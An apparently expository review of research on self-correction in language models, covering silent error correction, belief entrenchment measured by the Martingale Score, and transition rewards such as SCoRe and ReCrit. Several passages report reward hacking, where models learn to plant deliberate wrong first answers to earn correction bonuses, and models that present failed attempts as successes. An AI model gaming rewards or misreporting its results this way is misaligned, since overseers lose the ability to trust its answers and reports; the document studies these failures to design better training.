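Reasoning models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes at the start of the models' reasoning. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers inserted the false statement that 3 + 4 = 6. The model used this sum in its reasoning and concluded there that she earns $20, but its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct amount, $18.

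Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output silently corrected 55% to 77% of the GSM8K problems with planted errors, reaching the right answer without acknowledging the error. They openly corrected less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected 43% openly and 20% silently. The same three models silently corrected 69% to 72% of newly written problems, so memorised answers can't explain the result. They also often recovered when Phan and colleagues hid the question, which shows that they weren't simply ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again.

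Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability. A simpler possibility is that the model recalculated 3 + 4 while writing its answer, without detecting that the earlier sum was wrong. Hiding the question doesn't rule this out, because the faulty reasoning still contained the numbers.

The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the 8B model reached a right answer after wrong reasoning on 1.9% of all questions, and the other models did so on 0.5% or fewer. Among only the questions where its reasoning was wrong, the 8B model's rate was about 11%, still far below its rate for planted errors. A model can easily redo a sum it would normally get right, but it is likely to repeat a mistake caused by its own misunderstanding. The self-correction blind spot likewise looked much easier to remove when the errors were planted.

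Phan and colleagues also found a pattern of activity that distinguished silent corrections from ordinary right answers. Strengthening it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The pattern therefore affects error correction, whether or not it means the model knows about an error. Strengthening it helped little on ordinary problems. On GSM8K, the 8B model's accuracy didn't change and the 14B model's fell by one point.

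### Checks that only confirm

In one version of the egg problem, Phan and colleagues added "Wait" after the planted mistake. The model wrote that something didn't seem right, repeated that six eggs were used and ten sold, and confirmed the $20. It then gave $18 as its final answer.

*First Try Matters* found that, in long reasoning, more than 90% of reflections after a candidate answer kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which suggests that suspected mistakes weren't the main trigger for reflection.

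Checks of intermediate steps follow the same pattern. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify these checks and found that 85% to 95% only confirmed the earlier result. Skipping checks that had rarely helped in similar cases reduced token use by up to 20.3% with little effect on accuracy.

Some checks are useful, though. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that among steps a model had explicitly corrected during its reasoning, the share that were correct rose from 64% to 84%. Comparing the first candidate answer with the final one would miss any corrections made before that first answer.

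Reflections in training data may also help indirectly, by improving a model's first answer. *First Try Matters* trained two models on reasoning that ended at either the first or the sixth candidate answer, using the same total number of tokens. The longer examples raised final accuracy by about four points on average, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. All the examples reached the right answer and then repeated it, so the models had little chance to learn to abandon a wrong one.

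### Errors that survive accurate feedback

Models sometimes fail to correct an answer even after being told what is wrong with it, which suggests that they don't keep wrong answers only because they are unaware of the error. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the right answer and, for some tests, a full solution. The feedback explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the AIME mathematics problems, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the level they should have reached by using all the feedback correctly.

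Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the remaining errors of two versions of Claude 3.7. An error counted as "feedback resistance" if the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it.

| Test | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 72.4% | 71.7% |
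| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 100% | 100% |

These shares cover only the errors left after ten rounds. The word "resistance" also suggests more stubbornness than the experiment can show. A model told that its answer to a trivia question is wrong may lack the information to correct it, and a model told which step of a proof fails may be unable to repair it. Models did behave more stubbornly on multiple-choice questions, often returning to the same one or two options after being told that those options were wrong.

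Knowing that an answer is wrong is not enough for a model to correct it. Neither high confidence, familiarity with the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps explained the failures, and different models got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 new answers and discarding those already marked wrong improved accuracy, but the models still fell short. Jiang and colleagues found no mechanism that explained the remaining failures.

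### Failures that models don't report

Admitting an error is easier than fixing it, but whether a model admits its errors after training can still depend on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught a small model to say when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

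Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made the models admit mistakes more often and more consistently between runs. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong didn't make the admissions more consistent. Difficulty starting an admission seems to have held these models back more than a lack of evidence that they were wrong. But Feng and colleagues say they can't tell whether a model that didn't admit a mistake had failed to recognise it or had recognised it without saying so.

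Rewards for admitting errors can help only if the model still sometimes admits them, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that never appears in its samples. Feng and colleagues tried to preserve this behaviour by penalising drift from the starting model on failed attempts only. In the small model, the penalty more than halved the variation between runs but also lowered accuracy on the puzzles. In a 7B model, the share of failures that ended in silence fell from 21% to 2%, while the share that the model presented as successes fell only from 27% to 14%.

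## Measuring entrenched beliefs without an answer key

Rewarding a model for admitting errors requires a way to tell which of its answers are wrong. Forecasts about next year and disputes about values have no answer key, but researchers can still track how a model's confidence changes as it reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the term belief entrenchment for a systematic tendency to update towards what one already believed, whatever the evidence.

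### The Martingale property

Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that the Australian parliament met in Melbourne in 1920, and expects that more thought will raise this to 80%. Then it already has grounds for 80% and should give that number. A rational reasoner can't predict from its current belief which way its next update will go on average. This is called the Martingale property. In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

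If looking up the date would settle the question, a rational model that is 70% confident has a 70% chance of rising to 100% and a 30% chance of falling to zero. The rise is more likely but smaller, so the model's average confidence after the lookup is still 70%. A test therefore has to measure the size of updates and not just count how many go up.

He and colleagues do this with a regression, which fits a straight line to a model's beliefs on many questions:

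change in belief = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × prior belief + error

The prior belief is the probability of an answer before the reasoning, and the change is the later probability minus the prior. The Martingale Score is the slope, *β*₁, from regressing the change on the prior. It should be about zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which is entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, which suggests overreaction to new considerations.

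| Prior belief | Belief after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.10 |

The average prior here is 0.5 and the average change is zero. To find the slope, multiply each prior's distance from 0.5 by its change, add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

(0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35

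A belief that starts 0.1 higher therefore changes by an extra 0.035 on average. The calculation never uses the right answers.

### Scores on forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. tested six models on forecasting, opinion and paper-review questions. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and the opinion questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their views. For the paper-review questions, the models read the abstract and reviews of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and decided whether the conference should accept it. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves.

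The table shows the scores for step-by-step reasoning without a system prompt. The scores are per step, so at a score of 0.10, two beliefs that start 0.5 apart move another 0.05 apart, on average, at the next step.

| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
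| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

He and colleagues also ran every test with two other prompts, one asking for critical thinking and one telling the model to argue only for its existing belief. Across all three prompt settings, 51 of the 54 step-by-step scores were positive, 48 of them significantly. With debate, 12 of the 18 forecast scores were negative and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero, but all 18 paper-review scores were positive.

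The one-sided prompt offers a check on the measure, because a model that follows it should look more entrenched. These are the average step-by-step scores across the six models:

| System prompt | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think critically | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Argue only for the existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

The measure passes this check on forecasts but fails it on paper reviews, where three of the six models had negative scores under the one-sided prompt. This may be a ceiling effect. A model that commits fully in its first sentence has little room to become more confident, so very one-sided reasoning can get a low score. The published average for step-by-step paper reviews, 0.086, matches the individual results only if the negative scores are counted as positive. The average is 0.057 when they keep their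 signs.

### Whose beliefs the judge records

Another model, usually GPT-4o, estimated the beliefs in these experiments by reading the question and the list of reasoning steps and filling in a probability after each step. He et al. chose this method because models' own confidence figures are often unreliable, and because users also have to infer a model's confidence from its text.

However, the prompt instructed the judge to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including its belief before the first step. The score therefore partly measures how the text persuades GPT-4o, whose belief may differ from the one the reasoning model would report if asked. The judge also received the whole list at once, so later steps may have influenced its ratings of earlier ones.

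GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models used as judges, and at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two human judges, who each rated no more than 20 problems. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of GPT-4o explains the results, but it doesn't show that any of the judges identified the reasoning model's own belief.

### The link to forecasting accuracy

He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with forecasting accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25.

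The association remained in regressions that controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt. He and colleagues say they demonstrated causality, but a correlation between setups can't establish it, since something else about the reasoning could have worsened both scores. They also used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so the result covers overreaction as well as entrenchment. They found no link on paper reviews, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

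### A model that never changes its mind

The Martingale Score does not detect a model's failure to revise its beliefs at all, which can account for many retained errors. A model that never changed its initial beliefs, for example by staying 90% confident in Canberra through ten rounds of critique, would score zero, the same as a perfectly rational model. The base model in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, which left 95% of its answers unchanged, might well score near zero.

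The slope also misses some predictable changes, so a zero slope is necessary but not sufficient for the Martingale property. If a model raises all its beliefs by 0.1 whatever their starting point, its next update is predictable, but the slope is zero. The intercept, *β*₀, would show this drift.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a stricter test, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which correlates a model's updates with those that Bayes' rule implies for the same evidence. A model that ignores the evidence can't score highly. But the researcher has to specify how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, which is feasible in a game with fixed rules and seldom feasible for a paragraph of self-criticism.

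### Noise in the measured beliefs

Errors in measuring the prior push the slope down. If the judge happens to rate a prior too high, the next rating will probably be lower, so the belief seems to fall. If the judge rates the prior too low, the belief seems to rise. For a rational reasoner whose measurement errors are independent, the slope comes out at about:

− noise variance / (variance of true priors + noise variance)

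If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, this is −0.0025 / 0.065, or −0.038. He and colleagues found an average score of about the same size but the opposite sign (0.037) for step-by-step forecasts.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived this bias and checked it on a simulated rational agent. The ordinary calculation gave a slope of −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction. Their correction gave a slope of 0.002. It also uses the belief from one step earlier, whose measurement error is independent of the later errors. A single round of self-critique yields only two beliefs, so a researcher would need another measurement of the prior to apply the correction.

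This kind of noise can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, whose true values may be higher, but it could explain some of the negative ones. If the judge makes the same error at both steps, the error mostly cancels out of the change and affects the scores less.

Even after the correction, Akke and colleagues found overreaction instead of entrenchment in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw each batch's results before choosing the next. Their scores were negative at every step, even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with arbitrary labels. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

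These findings don't contradict those of He and colleagues, whose models could respond only to their own reasoning. Their setting is closer to a self-critique loop, which also brings in no new data, although their models are older. Kumaran and colleagues compared models with Bayes' rule and also found that they overreacted to contrary advice from outside.

### Caution that looks like entrenchment

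A model can get a positive score because its initial ratings were too cautious. Suppose that answers it rates at 70% are right 80% of the time, and answers it rates at 30% are right 20% of the time. After reasoning, it moves the first group to 80% and the second to 20%. The slope is 0.5, higher than in the worked example, but the expected Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.16.

This model violates the Martingale property because its first beliefs made poor use of what it knew. But it isn't rationalising, since its reasoning brought its confidence into line with its knowledge. An underconfident judge could produce the same pattern by starting near 50% and only slowly accepting what a sound argument had already established. Distinguishing these cases from entrenchment requires known answers for at least a sample of the questions.

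### A property of many questions

A single update cannot violate the Martingale property. A model that goes from 80% to 90% may have recalled a relevant fact, or its reasoning may have raised its confidence without good reason. The score measures a tendency across a set of questions, and He and colleagues used more than 100 questions for each setup.

The result also depends on which questions go into the set. If a model is entrenched on politics and overreacts on sport, a set that mixes the two topics can score zero. And if nearly all its priors are close to 90%, there is too little spread to estimate a slope reliably.

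### Training on the score

No published experiment appears to have used the Martingale Score as a training reward. He and colleagues suggest trying this in future work, and say that a fall in both the Martingale Score and the Brier score would be evidence that the measure is useful. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* introduces software that includes the Martingale property among its measures and can train models on its evaluation signals, but the rewards named in the paper are the Brier score and reasoning coverage, the share of considerations in a human-written answer that the model also mentions.

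Its companion post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, reports that when models trained on one measure of truth-seeking were tested on a different measure or subject, the training failed to help or did harm about half the time. Training a model to lower its Martingale Score might therefore not improve its forecasts.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on a related property. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in context. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. They fine-tuned the models to match their early probabilities to their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift.

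Including five sample answers in the prompt changed Llama's accuracy by no more than about a point. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on commonsense questions but rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on academic ones. The method would teach a model to start with the answer it would eventually settle on, and Kim and colleagues warn that this stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

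Other training methods address similar problems with different signals. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers, and the models tended to propose examples that fitted their current guess. Prompts that discouraged this raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Training models to avoid the tendency without the prompt also helped on another reasoning test and on correcting mathematics. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards confidence that builds gradually during the reasoning, but calculating the reward requires the right answer. The method also penalises a model for reaching the right answer too early, which would be unfair to a model that simply remembers an answer such as Melbourne. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) uses the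 Martingale property to help assign credit to individual actions in robot-control models and does not address entrenched beliefs.

If a developer rewarded a Martingale Score close to zero, the model could earn the reward most easily by no longer changing its beliefs. In a self-critique loop, that would preserve every wrong first answer. A model could also lower a positive score by stating its initial confidence erratically, which would add noise without making its reasoning fairer. Because a judge reads the beliefs from the text, a model could learn to add superficial objections that keep the judge's estimate steady while it defends the same answer. If the reward instead grew as the score fell below zero, the model would learn to abandon answers it had good reason to keep.

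Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for each response, and the score belongs to the whole set. A developer could divide it up by penalising each response for its contribution to the slope:

penalty = change in belief × (prior belief − average prior)

With an average prior of 0.5, a model that goes from 70% to 90% on Melbourne gets a penalty of 0.04, even if it became more confident because it remembered when parliament moved. If it drops to 50% for no reason, it gets a reward of 0.04. Over many questions, justified increases and decreases should cancel out for a rational reasoner, but training on each reward would still make the model less confident in its strong beliefs, including true ones.

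## Rewards for the change between two attempts

A transition reward depends on whether the first answer and the revision are each right, so it can be higher for correcting a mistake than for being right both times. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SCoRe in 2024. It was among the first methods to make intrinsic self-correction clearly helpful on average, and several later transition rewards build on it or try to fix its flaws.

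### Why examples of corrections weren't enough

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition problems from the MATH test and then revise its answers. One training set, built with a method called STaR, kept only the cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another, called Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They also made a larger version of each set by adding cases in which both answers were right.

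| Training | First answer | Revision | Corrections | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR plus kept answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT plus kept answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

No training set raised corrections above 5.4% of all problems. Training examples in which the first answer was kept prevented harmful revisions but also discouraged useful ones, and the Pair-SFT model stopped correcting anything. This is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then makes no real changes at the second attempt. The fine-tuned models often repeated their first answer unchanged.

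The other problem was distribution shift, the mismatch between the mistakes in the examples and those the model makes after training. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own. This also happened with code. A Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, compared with 47.3% before training, but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

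Reinforcement learning avoids distribution shift because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it didn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct revisions, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't change. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems by getting the first answer right and copying it. Learning to correct mistakes earns no extra reward on those problems, even though only correction helps when the first answer to a new problem is wrong.

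### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe's first stage prevents the copying strategy. It rewards only the revision, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't increase its reward by improving its first attempt, so it has to improve its revisions. For mathematics, the penalty on the first attempt was ten times as strong as the ordinary KL penalty.

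The second stage rewards both attempts. Let *r*₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r*₂ be the same for the revision. The revision also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, so the bonus is 10 when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer, −10 when it makes a right answer wrong, and zero when correctness doesn't change.

They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro on a set of short programming tasks. HumanEval is a programming test that the training didn't cover.

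| Test | Method | First answer | Revision | Corrections | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH | Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| MATH | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | Original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval | Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval | Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
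| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, SCoRe raised the net change in accuracy between attempts from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from fewer harmful revisions and only 1.2 from extra corrections, so the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The SCoRe model corrected 29 of the 500 test problems, two more than Pair-SFT, although it had fewer wrong answers to correct. On HumanEval, the share of problems corrected nearly doubled, which is better evidence that the method teaches correction.

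Removing parts of the method gave these results on MATH:

| Version | First answer | Revision | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Rewards for a single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

The bonus added 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Training on two attempts mattered more. But a model trained on single attempts and never asked for a revision would get 61.8%, so the practical gain from SCoRe's second attempt is 2.6 points.

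Revising answers also raised accuracy more than sampling extra ones. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4%, while voting among 16 answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5%. Kumar and colleagues trained the model on only one round of revision, and accuracy levelled off soon after the second attempt.

SCoRe doesn't seem to prepare a model for disagreement. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* applied the method to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, then challenged their answers with other models' arguments. The trained models answered more questions correctly at first, but gave up right answers under challenge about as often as the original models did.

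### What the bonus pays for

Adding up all the rewards in SCoRe's second stage gives:

total = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = (1 − α)*r*₁ + (1 + α)*r*₂

When α is above 1, a right first answer lowers the total. These are the totals with α at 10:

| First answer → revision | Reward for correctness | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
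| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that can already answer correctly that the Australian parliament met in Melbourne in 1920 would earn 2 points for giving that answer twice, but 11 for answering Canberra and then correcting itself. If training credited the first attempt with the total, the model would learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose.

SCoRe avoids this through its discount factor, which sets how much of a later reward counts towards an earlier step. Kumar and colleagues set it to zero, so the first attempt gets credit only for *r*₁ and the bonus affects only the revision. On HumanEval, SCoRe's first answers solved only two fewer of the 164 problems than the original model's did.

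This choice also changes what the bonus does. By the time the model writes its revision, the first answer is fixed, and the revision's reward is:

(1 + α)*r*₂ − α*r*₁

The model can no longer affect the second term. After a wrong first answer, it earns 11 points for a right second answer and 0 for a wrong one. After a right first answer, it earns 1 point for keeping it and loses 10 for changing it to a wrong one. In both cases, a right second answer is worth 11 points more than a wrong one, so on average the bonus has the same effect as multiplying an ordinary reward for a right second answer by 11.

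Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a heavy penalty on harmful revisions, but it gives the model no more reason to keep right answers than to correct wrong ones. It can still help by making revisions count for more in training, relative to first answers and the KL penalty. That would fit the modest effect they saw when they removed it.

With a discount factor γ above zero, the first attempt's credit becomes:

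(1 − γα)*r*₁ + γ(1 + α)*r*₂

Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α reduced to 1, which gives a reward of 0.2*r*₁ + 1.6*r*₂. The best strategy under this reward is to answer correctly the first time and then repeat the answer, and the model did end up not correcting itself. With α at 10, the reward would be −7*r*₁ + 8.8*r*₂. A model would then earn 8.8 for deliberately answering wrong and correcting itself, but only 1.8 for answering correctly both times. They don't report trying that combination, but other researchers have trained models with rewards that favour a bad first attempt.

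### Mistakes made on purpose

In Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, the reward for a pair of programs was the improvement from one to the next plus a fraction *w* of the first program's score:

reward = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + *w* × *r*₁

Each score is the share of tests that the program passes, and both attempts receive the whole reward. With *w* at 0, the reward is the revision's score minus the first attempt's, and the models learned to lower their first score. With *w* at 1, only the revision's score counts, and the two attempts became so similar that the models didn't learn to correct themselves. Setting *w* to 2 made training unstable.

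Cho and colleagues settled on 0.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B then got 45.0% of programs right on the first attempt and 54.2% on the second. It corrected 11.0% of all programs and broke 1.8%. When they trained only the revision, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.6%.

Even with *w* at 0.5, a wrong program followed by a perfect one earns 1 and two perfect programs earn 0.5, so a model could gain by planting mistakes that it was sure to fix. But most of this small model's mistakes were real ones that it couldn't reliably fix. It kept about 96% of its right first programs and repaired about 20% of the wrong ones. If each program counts as either right or wrong, starting with a right program earned about 0.46 on average and starting with a wrong one earned 0.20.

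In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, to write an answer, a marker and a revised answer in a single response. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.75 for keeping a right one, 0 for keeping a wrong one and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason its way to the right answer, state a wrong one and then make a trivial correction, and its overall reasoning got worse.

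This reward equals *r*₂ − 0.25*r*₁, so its penalty for a right first answer is half that in the reward for small coding models. The larger model may have learned to give a wrong answer first and then correct it because it was more often able to give the right answer from the start, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and formats.

Ding and colleagues fixed the problem by training the model only on its revisions and penalising drift in its first answers. In a later stage they trained it on first answers too, but only when the rewards for the first answer and the revision didn't conflict.

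Real corrections were also scarce. Adding "Wait" to the output of a related reasoning model produced a correction in at most 0.3% of cases, and the share stayed below 1% with a prompt that encouraged correction during training. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar problem in Korean, where training didn't get models to correct their mistakes if they had too little reasoning ability in the language.

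To produce more examples, Ding and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question and combined every first answer with every revision, which gave 64 pairs for each question. They then chose a balanced set of successes and failures, favoring pairs that went from wrong to right. The trained model scored 9.5 points higher than the original across seven tests, but this gain includes general improvement in reasoning as well as better correction.

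*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measurements of deliberate mistakes, from a model trained to write code that reproduces a chart. After its first attempt, the model received outside feedback, either the chart its code had drawn or the error message. The scores below measure how closely the chart's text, colours, type and layout match the original.

| Training | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
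|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the second score | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Plus a bonus for improving | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Plus the bonus and credit for the first score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Several revisions of one shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then both attempts | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

The bonus was only 0.1 on a scale where a perfect chart scored 1, yet it led the model to write very poor code in its first attempt. Judged by net change alone, this method would look like the best in the table. Giving credit for the first score stopped the model from writing poor first attempts but brought back copying. The best final scores came from training first on several revisions of the same attempt, which the model couldn't make worse, and then on both attempts with no bonus.

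A reward can also directly remove the incentive to plant mistakes. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, the model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, rules on that argument and gives a final answer. A right first answer earns 1. A right final answer also earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer without having seen it. A planted mistake can therefore earn at most 2, the same as keeping a right answer. In both cases, an accurate ruling adds 0.4.

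The method subtracts 0.5 each for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting an argument whose answer was right. The penalties are equal so that the model doesn't learn to keep its answers too often or give them up too often. When given arguments from 11 leading models, models trained this way gave up right answers less often than ordinarily trained ones, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma-2 9B.

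### ReCrit's separate weights

SCoRe's bonus gives equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and protecting a right one. In Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, each of the four outcomes has its own weight:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correction | 1.0 |
| Kept correct answer | 0.6 |
| Retained error | −0.1 |
| Harmful revision | −1.0 |

The model answers a science question and then gets a message that challenges its answer, neutrally asks it to check, or agrees with it. The training program picks the tone at random, so the tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right, and the message doesn't reveal the right answer. If every message were critical, the model could learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized, and if every message were friendly, it could learn never to change it.

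Like SCoRe, ReCrit focuses training mainly on the revision. This matters because a model would receive a reward of 1.0 for deliberately making a mistake and then correcting it, but only 0.6 for giving a correct answer and keeping it.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters and tested them on chemistry, biology and earth science. They compared ReCrit with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. When training with GRPO, they rewarded only the final answer. Critique-GRPO adds written critiques. The figures are averages over the three tests.

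| Model | Training | First answer | Revision | Corrections | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 39.2% | 38.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 4B | GRPO | 41.1% | 40.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 4B | Critique-GRPO | 39.0% | 41.7% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 4B | ReCrit | 37.9% | 51.5% | 19.1% | 5.5% |
| 9B | None | 45.3% | 45.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 9B | GRPO | 47.3% | 47.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 9B | Critique-GRPO | 46.6% | 48.9% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
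| 9B | ReCrit | 46.6% | 55.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% |

ReCrit had by far the best final accuracy on both models, and better first answers can't explain its lead. But it also turned more correct answers into wrong ones than any other method in the table, which is surprising because it was designed to prevent that.

The likely cause is a step in ReCrit that Xu and colleagues call finalisation, which has little to do with the reward. After the revision, a separate fine-tuned model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. Xu and colleagues say that this makes the format of the answers consistent, but because the model reasons about the question again, it can also act as a third attempt. They describe finalisation only as a part of ReCrit, so the other methods apparently did not use it.

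Their ablation on the 9B model adds the parts one at a time:

| Version | First answer | Revision | Corrections | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 45.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the final answer | 44.9% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Reward for the transition | 45.9% | 50.1% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Plus tuned weights for the four outcomes | 46.1% | 51.2% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
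| Plus more weight on the revision | 46.6% | 53.0% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Plus finalisation | 46.6% | 55.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The original model corrected 5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6% of its right ones. Training improved these rates to about 15% and 3.6% before finalisation, which then raised them to 25% and 10%. Without finalisation, ReCrit's lead over Critique-GRPO on the 9B model falls from 6.7 points to 4.1. There is no matching ablation for the 4B model, where finalisation could account for more of the much larger gain.

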